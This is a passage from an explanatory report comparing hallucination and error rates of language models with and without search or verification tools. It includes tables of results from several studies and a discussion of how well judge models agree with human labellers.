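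The table gives the percentage of hallucinated claims, or of hallucinated answers in programming. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning on.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
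| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search helped both models a great deal on average, but each did slightly worse with it in one subject. The averages also understate the accuracy of models without search, because a model citing from memory may attach the wrong source to a true fact, and the test counts that claim as hallucinated.

Most of the errors that remain after search are claims that the cited source doesn't support. On research papers, search reduced the share of claims with a wrong or invented reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Even with search, the source still failed to support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's. Some papers were available only as PDFs, which the models couldn't open. A check that only confirms that a source exists would therefore miss most of these errors, but one that reads the full text could find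 many of them.

The HalluHard judge is itself a check of this kind. To test it, two postgraduates each spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers. They agreed on 92.5% of verdicts about whether a source supported a claim. The judge matched their consensus on 87.9%, and SAFE, which reads only search snippets, matched it on 81.8%. The difference is only about seven claims, all from research questions. Fan and colleagues used the judge to score the models rather than to correct their answers, so the results don't show how much accuracy would rise if a model revised the claims that failed.

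AI laboratories often don't report error rates both with and without a tool, a comparison that a buyer would need to judge whether the tool improves accuracy. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates for real ChatGPT traffic with browsing on. GPT-5 with reasoning made incorrect claims 4.5% of the time, o3 12.7% and GPT-4o 12.9%. GPT-5 made at least one major error in 4.8% of its responses, and o3 did so in 22.0%. These models all had the same tool, so the figures show that the choice of model matters a great deal. The chart has no results with browsing off, so readers can't tell from it how browsing affected accuracy.

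Some 2026 tests described earlier did add a separate check, such as the compulsory second look for Claude Sonnet 5 or the citation program for Claude Sonnet 4.6, to a recent model on narrower tasks. Both of these tests studied how to arrange a check, and neither compared it with a majority vote using the same amount of compute.

On many established tests, the strongest models now make too few errors for such a comparison. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems. If a generator is right 98% of the time, a filter with T1's error rates would raise accuracy to 99% among the answers it passes. But out of every 1,000 answers, it would discard about 42 right ones to remove 11 wrong ones. The false rejection rate therefore matters more for a generator this strong than it did for T1's small models, and a test that reports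 only accuracy would not show how many right answers were discarded.

### Gains by task, model and baseline

The next table lists the comparisons in which the difference between the two columns comes closest to isolating the tool's effect. In the last four rows, either the generator itself had the search tool or a judge replaced a majority vote, so the difference measures something broader.

| Study | Task | Model and baseline | Without | With | Change |
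|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | Long factual answers, pairs | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% | +18 |
| Findeis and colleagues | Long factual answers, pairs | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% | +2 |
| Findeis and colleagues | RewardMATH, pairs | GPT-4o, short prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% | +17.3 |
| Findeis and colleagues | RewardMATH, pairs | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 87.9% | 92.6% | +4.6 |
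| Findeis and colleagues | Hard programming, pairs | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% | +34 |
| *Beyond Output Correctness* | Reasoning about new functions | GPT-4o-mini, same judge | 64.7% | 69.1% | +4.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | PPE Correctness, pairs | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 65.5% | 65.7% | +0.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | PPE Correctness, single answers | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.1% | 56.7% | −4.4 |
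| Xu and colleagues | PPE Correctness, pairs | Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 74.8% | 78.0% | +3.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MATH500, best of 128 | Qwen3-4B, same two-way review | 77.4% | 79.0% | +1.6 |
| Fan and colleagues | Claims and code free of hallucination | GPT-5.2 answering alone | 46.2% | 61.8% | +15.6 |
| Fan and colleagues | Claims and code free of hallucination | Claude Opus 4.5 answering alone | 40.0% | 69.8% | +29.8 |
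| Xu and colleagues | AIME, best of 16 | Qwen2.5-32B, majority vote | 8 of 60 | 27 of 60 | +32 |
| Xu and colleagues | AIME, best of 16 | Qwen3-32B with reasoning, majority vote | 50 of 60 | 49 of 60 | −2 |

*Changes are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.*

The rows use different measures, so a five-point change in one isn't equivalent to a five-point change in another. Comparisons within a study are safer. In the tests by Findeis and colleagues, the better prompt reduced the apparent gain from tools by about nine tenths on long factual answers and by about three quarters on RewardMATH. On hard programming problems, tools still added 34 points with the better prompt.

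A stronger judge can make better use of a tool, as the difference between Gemini and the untrained Qwen judge suggests, but a stronger generator leaves the judge less to correct, as the last two rows show. Upgrading both at once could therefore increase or reduce the gain from checking, and the old measurements no longer apply.
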